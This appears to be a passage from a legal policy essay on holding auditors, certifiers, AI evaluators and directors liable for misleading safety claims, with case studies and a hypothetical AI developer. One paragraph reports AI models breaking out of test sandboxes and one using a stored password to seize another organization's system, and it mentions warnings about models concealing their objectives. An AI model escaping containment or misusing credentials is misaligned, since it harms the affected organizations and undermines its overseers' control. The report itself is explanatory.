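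Investors have been less successful. Shareholders registered claims of about €8.5 billion against Wirecard, whose remaining assets were about €650 million (Fiedler 2025, *BGH*), so EY is the obvious defendant with money. In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that shareholders can't pursue EY through the collective case against Wirecard. That procedure covered only false information given to the market, and Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts along with EY's opinion (Knauth 2026, *Wirecard-Skandal*). Shareholders can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor. Their lawyers welcomed the ruling and want to restart suspended lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). A lawyer quoted by MarketScreener says the collective procedure now covers auditors too, but not for a case this old.

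The October ruling is about procedure, but Oster could make the same argument. Larkfield published the sentence about Oster, so a law that punishes only the publisher of a false statement would not cover the evaluator whose name made it believable.

The Wirecard case also shows how powerful an auditor's refusal can be. When EY declined to approve the 2019 accounts, talks over new credit failed and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. If EY had refused in April 2017, the fraud might have ended three years earlier.

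### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The victims of Enron and Wirecard mostly lost money. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants by the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

PIP could sell the implants across Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. TÜV Rheinland earned ordinary certification fees as PIP's notified body, a type of certifier the AI Act also uses. Its inspectors read PIP's documents and made announced visits to the factory, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel before they came. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it, and there is little sign that it knew about the gel.

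Unlike Andersen and EY, TÜV Rheinland failed mostly by not looking for problems, and the legal question was how thoroughly it had to check. Courts had also not settled whether patients could claim damages from a notified body. In January 2017, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, about €60 million in total. Five months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a German patient's claim for €40,000.

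The German judges followed a ruling by the EU's highest court that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or examine business records. It must investigate only if it has evidence that something may be wrong, and the German judges saw no such evidence. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest court overturned that judgment in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in May 2021. The case against it relied heavily on PIP's purchase records, which showed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel to fill the implants it was selling.

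(The German position has softened since. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted in principle that a notified body can owe damages to patients, and sent a health insurer's case back to a lower court.)

Both countries applied the same European rules to the same inspections of the same factory. A certifier that can't predict whether it will owe €60 million or nothing has trouble deciding how much checking is worthwhile. A specific duty would be more useful, and the EU later required notified bodies to conduct surprise inspections of companies that make devices like these at least once every five years. An AI auditor who reviews only a developer's policies is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland's inspectors.

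### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified the dam as stable in June and September 2018.

The certifier, TÜV SÜD, calculated the dam's factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the forces pushing it toward failure. A dam at 1.0 is on the point of collapse. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the danger that the wet waste would suddenly behave like a liquid. Specialists had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers justified their certificate with a minimum of 1.05.

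In a May 2018 email, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that the dam would probably fail the test, that strictly speaking they couldn't sign, and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD also earned money from other engineering work for Vale. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale rewarded compliant firms with contracts and punished the others. An earlier consultancy, Potamos, had calculated a similarly low factor of safety and would not accept it as safe, and Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD.

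On paper, TÜV SÜD and its staff faced the toughest liability of the four gatekeepers. Brazilian engineers answer personally for what they sign, submitting a false environmental report is a crime, and liability for environmental damage is strict and extends to indirect contributors. This liability did not deter the engineers, perhaps because they thought a collapse unlikely, in which case even a huge penalty would have had a small expected cost. Losing Vale's business was a much more immediate prospect.

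The police arrested two of the engineers within days, and in 2020 prosecutors charged five people from TÜV SÜD with homicide. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, for the damage. Victims' relatives and the municipality sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where hearings opened that September. TÜV SÜD denied legal responsibility.

Other certifiers changed their behavior quickly. In April 2019, Brazil's mining regulator stopped operations at more than 50 dams whose owners had no valid declaration of stability. Some of those dams were probably dangerous all along, but in other cases engineers may have refused to sign mainly because they had seen colleagues go to prison. As with going-concern warnings, the number of refusals doesn't show which reason was more common. Refusals made mainly out of fear of prison may be worth tolerating when a dam sits above people's homes.

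Of these cases, Brumadinho most resembles a claim that an AI model is "below the threshold." Specialists had recommended a safety margin, the measurement fell short of it, and the people under commercial pressure found a lower margin that the measurement met. A law could make this kind of substitution harder by requiring the developer or evaluator to state the threshold before running the test and to publish any later change beside the result.

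PIP and Brumadinho also weaken the argument that concern for reputation keeps certifiers honest. Investors read audit opinions and can avoid companies with bad auditors. But patients don't choose a notified body, and few people in the path of the dam would have known who certified it. The only customer either certifier had to please was the company it was checking. People who might be harmed by a misused AI model are in the same position, since most will never have read a system card.

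The harm was also irreversible. Damages can replace an investor's money, but here they would have come too late for the most important step, moving people away. Vale's offices and canteen stood directly below the dam. An honest refusal in June 2018 would have given Vale and the regulator seven months to empty them.

### The refusals nobody writes about

These four cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often gatekeepers fail. If Potamos had refused to approve the dam and Vale had then repaired it, hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of Potamos.

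Hindsight also makes warnings look more damning than they are. Suppose that in 50 out of 1,000 audits, the auditor threatens a qualified opinion and then signs after the client finds the missing documents. If 48 of those clients are honest, threatening and then signing is usually part of a good audit. EY's letters of March 2017 prove that it had doubts, but whether it was wrong to drop them depends on what Wirecard produced in the following three weeks, which is partly why the fight over EY's files matters.

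Many failures also never become known. Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many. Its former clients all had to find new auditors in 2002, while journalists and investors were searching them for the next Enron. If these companies were no more fraudulent than others, but their frauds came to light three times as often, then at most a third of frauds normally come to light. They estimated that 33% do, with a plausible range of 24–45%. This is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

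So case histories leave out both the honest refusals and most of the successful frauds, and nobody knows which omission is larger. American securities rules make refusals a little more visible by requiring a public company to disclose when its auditor leaves, and why. An AI law could include a similar rule at little expense. If Larkfield had to report every evaluator that declined to endorse a claim or quit before finishing, the public would learn about some refusals before a major failure, and Larkfield would find it harder to switch evaluators unnoticed.

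## Enforcement against misleading safety and technology claims

Wirecard's shareholders could not pursue EY through the collective case because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. American investors face a similar obstacle when they sue people who vouched for a false statement. Government agencies have more freedom to pursue those people but have rarely used it in cases about safety and technology.

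### What an investor has to prove

Most American lawsuits over misleading corporate statements rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. The investor must prove that:

1. the defendant made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors;
2. the defendant acted with scienter;
3. the statement was connected with buying or selling a security;
4. the investor relied on it;
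5. the investor lost money; and
6. the falsehood caused the loss.

Courts usually presume reliance if the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price should already reflect what the company has said. Scienter is much harder to establish because, under the 1995 Reform Act, investors must describe specific facts suggesting it before they can get any of the company's documents. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that those facts must make scienter at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.

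Suppose Larkfield's shares trade on a stock exchange and fall 20% when the government laboratory announces its result, and investors sue. Oster's private memo is the best evidence that Larkfield knew its sentence about Oster was misleading. But the investors can't demand the memo until they get past the first stage of the case, and to do that they need facts like those in the memo. The suit may therefore fail unless somebody leaks the memo.

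If the share price doesn't move, investors have no claim, however dangerous the model is. People hurt in a biological attack also have no claim under this rule unless they traded Larkfield's shares.

### Vague praise, opinions and silence

Courts also dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had praised its integrity and compliance before regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. The court thought the statements were too generic to mislead anyone.

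A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards could probably use the same defense. A false test score would be much harder to defend this way. Whether the defense works for a claim to have followed a framework depends on what the framework requires. If Larkfield's framework requires a named biology test before every release and Larkfield skipped it, "we followed our framework" is a false statement of fact.

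*Omnicare* (2015) is the leading case on statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its share offering documents that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees.

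*Omnicare* arose under Section 11 of the Securities Act, but several appeals courts now apply its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 too. A developer that rated catastrophic risk "very low" would be vulnerable to a claim if it had barely assessed the risk or had concealed an evaluator's disagreement. A concealment claim over Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research would be weaker, because METR published its criticism.

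Macquarie Infrastructure, the defendant in *Macquarie* (2024), owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil. Investors argued that SEC rules required the company to discuss new international shipping rules that were about to reduce demand for that oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission can't support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another rule required disclosure. Investors can still sue over a half-truth, where the missing fact makes something the company did say misleading.

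Larkfield's sentence about Oster is a half-truth. If Larkfield had never mentioned outside evaluation, its silence would have been a pure omission. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms are a harder case. Investors suing over a similar failure would have to identify a sentence in the risk report that the omission made misleading. The overall rating might qualify under *Omnicare* if readers would assume that the company had considered every large group with access to its models. The investors would also have to prove scienter, which they probably couldn't do if nobody had noticed the failure.

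### Why the people who helped mostly escape private suits

Three Supreme Court decisions protect secondary actors from most private suits under Rule 10b-5. A secondary actor is someone who helped with a misleading statement without making it.

The defendant in *Central Bank* (1994) was a gatekeeper. Central Bank of Denver was the trustee for bonds that financed public improvements at a Colorado property development. The land securing the bonds had to be worth at least 160% of what the bondholders were owed. The bank's appraiser thought the latest valuation looked optimistic, but the bank agreed to postpone an independent review until after a new bond sale. The borrower defaulted before the review was finished. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that investors can't sue someone for aiding another party's securities fraud.

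*Stoneridge* (2008) extended this protection to businesses that take part in a deceptive scheme without speaking to investors. The cable company Charter overpaid two suppliers for set-top boxes, and they returned the extra money by buying advertising from Charter, which counted the payments as revenue. The suppliers had allegedly backdated documents to disguise the deal. The Court held that investors had not relied on the suppliers' conduct, because the public never knew about it.

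*Janus* (2011) narrowed the meaning of "making" a statement. A fund management company had been heavily involved in preparing a fund's prospectuses, but the Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement makes it, and compared the company to a speechwriter.

Oster approved the sentence in the system card, but Larkfield decided whether to publish it, so Larkfield is probably the statement's only maker under *Janus*. If Oster had published the same statement in its own signed letter, it would be the maker of that statement, and investors could sue Oster, provided they could prove scienter and the other elements. This is why auditors, who sign their own opinions, can still be sued. The rule gives evaluators a bad incentive, since letting the developer paraphrase their findings is legally safer than publishing the findings themselves.

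*Lorenzo* (2019) limits this protection. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors a description of a company's assets that his boss had supplied, knowing it was false. Under *Janus*, he hadn't made the statement, but the Court held that knowingly spreading it with intent to defraud was itself a violation. Oster could therefore be liable if it sent Larkfield's card to potential investors, knowing it would mislead them.

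The SEC has broader powers than private plaintiffs. In 1995, Congress authorized it to sue aiders and abettors, and since 2010 it has been able to do so even if they were only reckless. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. It can also bring negligence cases over some false statements made in selling securities. Oster would be a plausible target because it wrote down the limits of its testing and then approved a sentence that concealed them.

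The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law and doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Under its endorsement guides, it can also hold endorsers responsible for misleading claims. But in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of getting refunds for consumers in federal court, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company has broken a specific rule.

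### Section 11 and Anthropic's share sale

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much tougher on gatekeepers. It covers the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. If that document contains an important falsehood, investors can sue everyone who signed it, every director and every underwriter. They can also sue any expert, such as an auditor or engineer, who consented to be named as having prepared or certified part of it, but the expert is liable only for that part.

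Investors don't have to prove scienter, and they usually don't have to prove reliance. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, because it alone has no due-diligence defense. In the best-known case, *BarChris* (1968), a company that built bowling alleys had published false figures. The court rejected the defenses of its directors, underwriters and auditor, including that of a director who had joined just before the offering and relied on what management told him.

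Section 11 now applies to a leading AI developer. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on November 18 and that the company and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Some safety statements in Anthropic's filings would be much easier for an investor to challenge than others. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which is probably too vague to support a legal claim. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that conceal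 their objectives, which could reduce Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added in a November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

The most specific disclosure concerns failures in testing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in a cybersecurity test run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model used a stored password to take control of another organization's system. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.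 If this disclosure were wrong in an important way, investors could sue without proving that anyone at Anthropic knew it was wrong.

Anthropic had not previously disclosed these failures, which suggests that the threat of Section 11 liability can push companies to disclose safety problems. A company takes a legal risk when it describes a problem as a possibility after it has already happened. Google's parent, Alphabet, paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a suit by investors who said it had concealed a software flaw and left its risk warnings unchanged. But one filing can't show that liability caused the disclosure. The White House had announced weeks earlier that AI companies must report incidents immediately, and Anthropic may have expected the failures to become public anyway.

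Warnings also protect the company that gives them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic downplays the danger and treats its models' misbehavior mostly as an ordinary business problem. He may be right, but an investor would struggle to show that the company hid a risk of catastrophe when it mentioned that risk in a risk section of about 94 pages.

If a false statement in the registration statement caused the shares to fall to $60, and every buyer in the offering could claim the $23 difference, damages would total about $22.5 billion. The 22 underwriters on the cover would share this risk, although the law limits each one's liability to the value of the shares it underwrote. Anthropic can't use the 1995 Reform Act's protection for forecasts because it doesn't cover initial public offerings.

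Section 11 of the Securities Act doesn't apply to most of the people who vouch for AI safety claims. It wouldn't cover an error in a system card unless the registration statement repeated the error or formally incorporated the card. An evaluator such as METR would be liable only if Anthropic had named it in the registration statement, with its consent, as the expert behind a particular claim. It could refuse consent, as the credit rating agencies did in 2010. Lawyers aren't liable merely for drafting the registration statement.

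Supporters of narrower liability argue that expanding it would discourage companies from selling shares to the public. SIFMA (2025), a trade group for securities firms, made this argument about Section 11 in a court brief, where it described public offerings as near 30-year lows. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court about the approach of the appeals court that covers California. Existing liability didn't deter Anthropic, or SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June. It may matter more to small developers, because a lawsuit would cost them more relative to the money they raise.

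### Boeing and Vale

The SEC's largest recent case about safety statements concerned the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing responded with a press release that emphasized pilot error and poor maintenance and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The SEC found that an internal review had already identified the plane's flight-control software as a safety issue, and that Boeing had begun redesigning it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved the release.

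A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. About six weeks later, Muilenburg told investors and reporters that there had been no surprise or gap in the plane's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged them only with negligence, so it did not have to prove intent. A court might have dismissed "as safe as any airplane" as puffery, but because Boeing settled, no judge ruled on the question. That statement looks worse next to the internal review, much as Larkfield's does next to Oster's memo.

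The payments were small for the people making them. Boeing's penalty was about 0.2% of its 2018 revenue, and Muilenburg had left with roughly $62 million in stock and pension benefits. The money was for harmed investors, not the families of the dead. (Shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.)

The SEC also sued Vale over the Brumadinho dam, alleging that the mining company had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and misled investors about the dam's safety. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. The SEC did not charge the dam's certifier, TÜV SÜD.

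### SolarWinds

The software company SolarWinds is a closer parallel to an AI developer because the disputed claims were technical and appeared on its website for customers. In 2020 it discovered that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into its updates, which about 18,000 customers had installed. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The website's "security statement" described strong passwords and tight limits on employees' access. According to the SEC, Brown and his colleagues knew that actual security was much worse. Before the attack, Brown had written in an internal presentation that the state of security left the company's critical assets in a very vulnerable position.

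In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He treated the company's general praise of its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, and he rejected claims about its risk warnings and its first announcement of the attack. But he let the fraud claims about the security statement continue, because the statement contained specific, allegedly false assertions and investors could read it too. A system card is also a technical document on a public website, so this part of the ruling suggests that investors could sue over one.

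The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025, before trial and without any payment from SolarWinds or Brown. The agency cited its discretion and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Private investors had already received a $26 million settlement in their own suit. Brown, the security chief, had still spent two years as a defendant, and that alone may discourage people from taking such jobs or writing candid presentations.

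### Exaggerated claims about AI

Agencies have brought cases about "AI washing," in which a company exaggerates its use of AI or what its AI can do. The table lists six that ended in settlements or agreed orders.

| Company | Agency | The claim | What the agency alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | It used clients' data in machine learning to choose investments | It had not developed this ability | $225,000 |
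| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for people to take restaurant orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
| Evolv | FTC, 2024 | Its AI scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless objects | It missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | None, but some schools could cancel contracts |
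| DoNotPay | FTC, 2025 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had not tested whether this was true | $193,000 |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Its accuracy on general text was 53% | None |

These companies paid $593,000 in total. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than five minutes. The agencies considered the companies' size and cooperation, so a large developer would probably pay more for a false claim, but the cases give little indication of how much more.

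These cases also mostly involve facts an investigator could check, such as whether a feature existed or how often it worked. None required an agency to show that a catastrophic risk was higher than the company had said.

The Evolv case is the most relevant to AI evaluators. Evolv had promoted favorable results from a testing center at the University of Southern Mississippi. The BBC reported that the public version of the center's report left out the finding that Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in 42% of walk-throughs. The FTC took action against Evolv but not against the center.

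Private suits have become more common. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) found that AI-related class actions, including suits alleging exaggerated abilities and suits alleging undisclosed risks, had increased from a handful a year to more than a dozen. Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) links the trend to investors' high expectations of AI and gaps between companies' claims and their performance. Counts of lawsuits filed don't show how many of the challenged statements were false.

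### The 2026 actions against AI developers

At least eight states are suing OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14, and also describes one by Iowa. Much of the states' case concerns harm to children and dangerous advice, but they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

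No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that a review of what it calls "misaligned models" found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. The states' evidence may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

The states may have trouble with the word "adequate", as investors do with vague promises. Their case would be stronger if they could identify a specific test that OpenAI said it had run but hadn't. State suits can still produce large sums. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms. This is about 90 times Boeing's penalty, although the claims against Meta went well beyond false statements.

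The FTC is also investigating. On October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The request for marketing documents suggests that the agency is comparing the companies' public claims with what their staff knew. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told reporters that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case.

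### How many cases reached an outside gatekeeper?

None of the concluded cases targeted a gatekeeper. The SEC's cases against Boeing, Vale and SolarWinds and the six AI cases in the table all targeted the company that made the claims. Two also named an insider, Muilenburg at Boeing and Brown at SolarWinds, but only Muilenburg paid a penalty. The eight states' suits and California's later one are against OpenAI, not anyone who tested its models.

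However, Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported in September that the FTC's investigation included one outside evaluator, METR. Their report does not suggest that METR is accused of deceiving anyone, and the FTC may only want METR's records of developers' models. Answering a 50-page demand could still be a serious expense for a nonprofit, and other evaluators may become more cautious about what they put in writing.

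Agencies sometimes punish gatekeepers. In 2014 TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. In 2010 the FTC accused ControlScan of awarding security seals with little or no checking, and the company's founder gave up $102,000. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and fined it $12 million for failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings.

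In each of these cases, the gatekeeper had issued a public certificate in its own name and promised to follow a defined procedure. The agency could prove its case by showing that the gatekeeper had skipped the procedure, without deciding whether a website was secure or a company's accounts were accurate. Oster, by contrast, promised the public nothing, and Larkfield described its work in one sentence. Requiring evaluators to publish signed reports of what they did would therefore make existing law much easier to use against dishonest evaluators.

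The FTC has also retreated from its broadest attempt to hold a secondary actor in AI liable. In 2024 it issued an order restricting Rytr's AI writing service because customers could use the service to produce fake reviews. It withdrew the order in December 2025.

### Does enforcement deter?

The best evidence comes from accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08, of which only 36 cents came from legal penalties. Boeing's fine may similarly have hurt it less than losing airlines' trust.

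The risk of losing its reputation deters a company from making false safety claims only if those claims harm people whose trust it needs. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the polluter, and an attack using an AI model would likewise mostly hurt people who don't do business with the developer. Deterring false claims about catastrophic risk may therefore have to depend more on legal penalties, which have been small so far.

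Hopkins (2018) tested whether investors' lawsuits prevent misreporting. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and other western states unexpectedly made fraud suits harder to bring. Misreporting then increased among companies in those states relative to companies elsewhere, which suggests that the lawsuits had deterred it. But many of the affected companies were in Silicon Valley, where the technology bubble burst soon afterwards, so the comparison with other states isn't perfect.

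Lawsuits may also affect how much companies say. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) studied three legal changes, including the 1999 ruling, and found that managers published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of litigation fell and more when it rose. If liability mainly made companies keep quiet, one would expect the opposite. Managers probably forecast more under greater risk because bad earnings become public within months anyway, so a company can reduce its damages by warning investors early. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model faces no such deadline, and saying nothing may still be its safest choice if nobody else is likely to find the ability.

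## Directors and lawyers as gatekeepers

California's complaint against OpenAI names the operating company, its nonprofit parent and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no director or lawyer. Directors and lawyers are better placed than an outside evaluator to stop a false safety claim. Delaware law already requires directors to oversee their companies, and a federal rule requires securities lawyers to report misconduct to their client's senior managers, but both duties are weaker in practice than they sound.

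### The duty to oversee

Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its courts rarely penalize directors for decisions that turn out badly, but they recognize a narrow duty to monitor the company. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, where any money recovered goes to the company. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he explained that a board must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

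In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's highest court adopted this duty and described two ways to breach it:

1. The directors never set up any reporting system.
2. They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings.

In either case, shareholders must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The directors of AmSouth, the bank in *Stone*, won because the bank had a system for reporting suspicious transactions, even though the system had worked so badly that the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

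Almost every such claim failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* lists later cases that followed *Marchand*, involving a drug company and a maker of car parts.

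Boeing's shareholders used the same theory after the two 737 MAX crashes. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let their claims against the directors proceed for both kinds of failure, as The D&O Diary (2021) recounts. The board had no mechanism for overseeing the safety of Boeing's planes before the first crash, and afterward the directors ignored signs that something was wrong with the 737 MAX. They first discussed the crash on an optional phone call more than three weeks later. The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, but a 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers.

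Shareholders can demand some company records before they sue, and the Boeing plaintiffs received more than 600,000 pages. If those records contained nothing helpful to the directors on some point, the judge was willing to assume that nothing helpful existed (Weil, 2021). This gives boards a good reason to discuss safety and keep minutes. But since 2025 a Delaware statute has mostly limited shareholders to formal board materials, which might not include a memo like Oster's.

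### What a board would have to ignore

A Larkfield shareholder would have the easiest case if the board had no process for hearing about safety tests. If the board had a safety committee that met every quarter, the shareholder would have to show that directors knew of a specific problem and deliberately did nothing. Oster's memo would be strong evidence if it had reached them. If a manager withheld it, the directors could reply that they relied on management's reports, which Delaware law generally allows.

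Directors' liability also depends partly on whether the warning they ignored concerned something illegal. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a derivative suit against the directors of SolarWinds, even though the full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the company found the Russian hack. The judge saw no sign that the directors had let the company break the law, and thought their poor oversight fell short of bad faith. A few years ago, an AI developer's directors could have made the same argument about most safety failures.

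SB 53 weakens that argument by making it illegal for developers to violate their safety frameworks or make misleading safety claims. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation may be wrong. A director who asked counsel about it and got a plausible answer would almost certainly be safe from liability, but one who knew it was right and let the practice continue would not be.

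Even then, a derivative suit can recover only what the company lost. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, as Fortune (2021) reported, whereas a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. A false safety claim that wins customers and never comes to light costs the developer nothing, so there's nothing to recover. The duty therefore gives directors a reason to prevent disasters that would hurt the company, but only an indirect reason to make sure a system card is true. (Delaware directors who knowingly mislead their own shareholders can be liable for that separately.)

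### Why outside directors rarely pay

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra), about 1% of what the crashes had cost the company, and their insurers paid all of it. Outside directors, those who aren't also managers, usually have three layers of protection.

The first is an exculpation clause in the company's charter, which excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986, and nearly every large company has one. They can't excuse bad faith, so oversight suits have to allege it. A Larkfield director who read the system card too quickly and missed an obvious problem would owe shareholders nothing under Delaware law.

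Since 2022, Delaware has let companies adopt charter clauses that exculpate officers, though not for claims brought on the company's behalf. Frankenreiter and Talley (2026), in *Sticky Charters?*, found that surprisingly few companies had adopted them more than three years later. An officer who signs a system card may therefore be more exposed to liability than a director who approves it.

The second layer is indemnity, a promise by the company to cover a director's costs. Delaware lets companies pay legal fees and, if the director acted in good faith, damages owed to outsiders. A company generally can't pay a settlement in a derivative suit, because it would be paying itself. Insurance, the third layer, can cover those settlements. Policies exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a court's final ruling that it happened, so both sides prefer to settle first. Insurers could in theory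 offer lower premiums in return for better oversight. Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the industry and found that insurers did very little of this.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) looked for every case since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves, and found 13 in 25 years. The best known are Enron, where ten outside directors paid $13 million, and WorldCom, where 12 paid about $25 million. In both cases the lead investors insisted that directors pay something personally.

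Black and colleagues call the conditions for such payments a "perfect storm": the company is insolvent and the damages exceed its insurance; the investors have a strong claim, usually under Section 11; and the directors who seem most to blame are rich enough to be worth pursuing. Black and colleagues expected payments to remain rare after Enron and WorldCom. According to The D&O Diary's *Outside Director Liability*, Larcker and Tayan still called personal liability for outside directors largely a myth in 2015. Their view is weaker evidence than a new count of payments would be, but the Boeing settlement is consistent with it.

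Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's estimate, is far from insolvent, so L in the earlier formula is close to zero for its outside directors and only R remains. Black and colleagues also think that the main threats to a careless director are lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation. These matter to someone who sits on boards for prestige, but a director who forces a delay may also lose standing, at least among investors.

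Nevada offers a rough test of whether personal liability affects directors' and officers' honesty. In 2001 it freed them from nearly all personal liability except for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. Barzuza and Smith (2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and Barzuza and Smith think that those already prone to bad reporting chose Nevada. The finding is consistent with liability making directors more careful, but it isn't good evidence for it.

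### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

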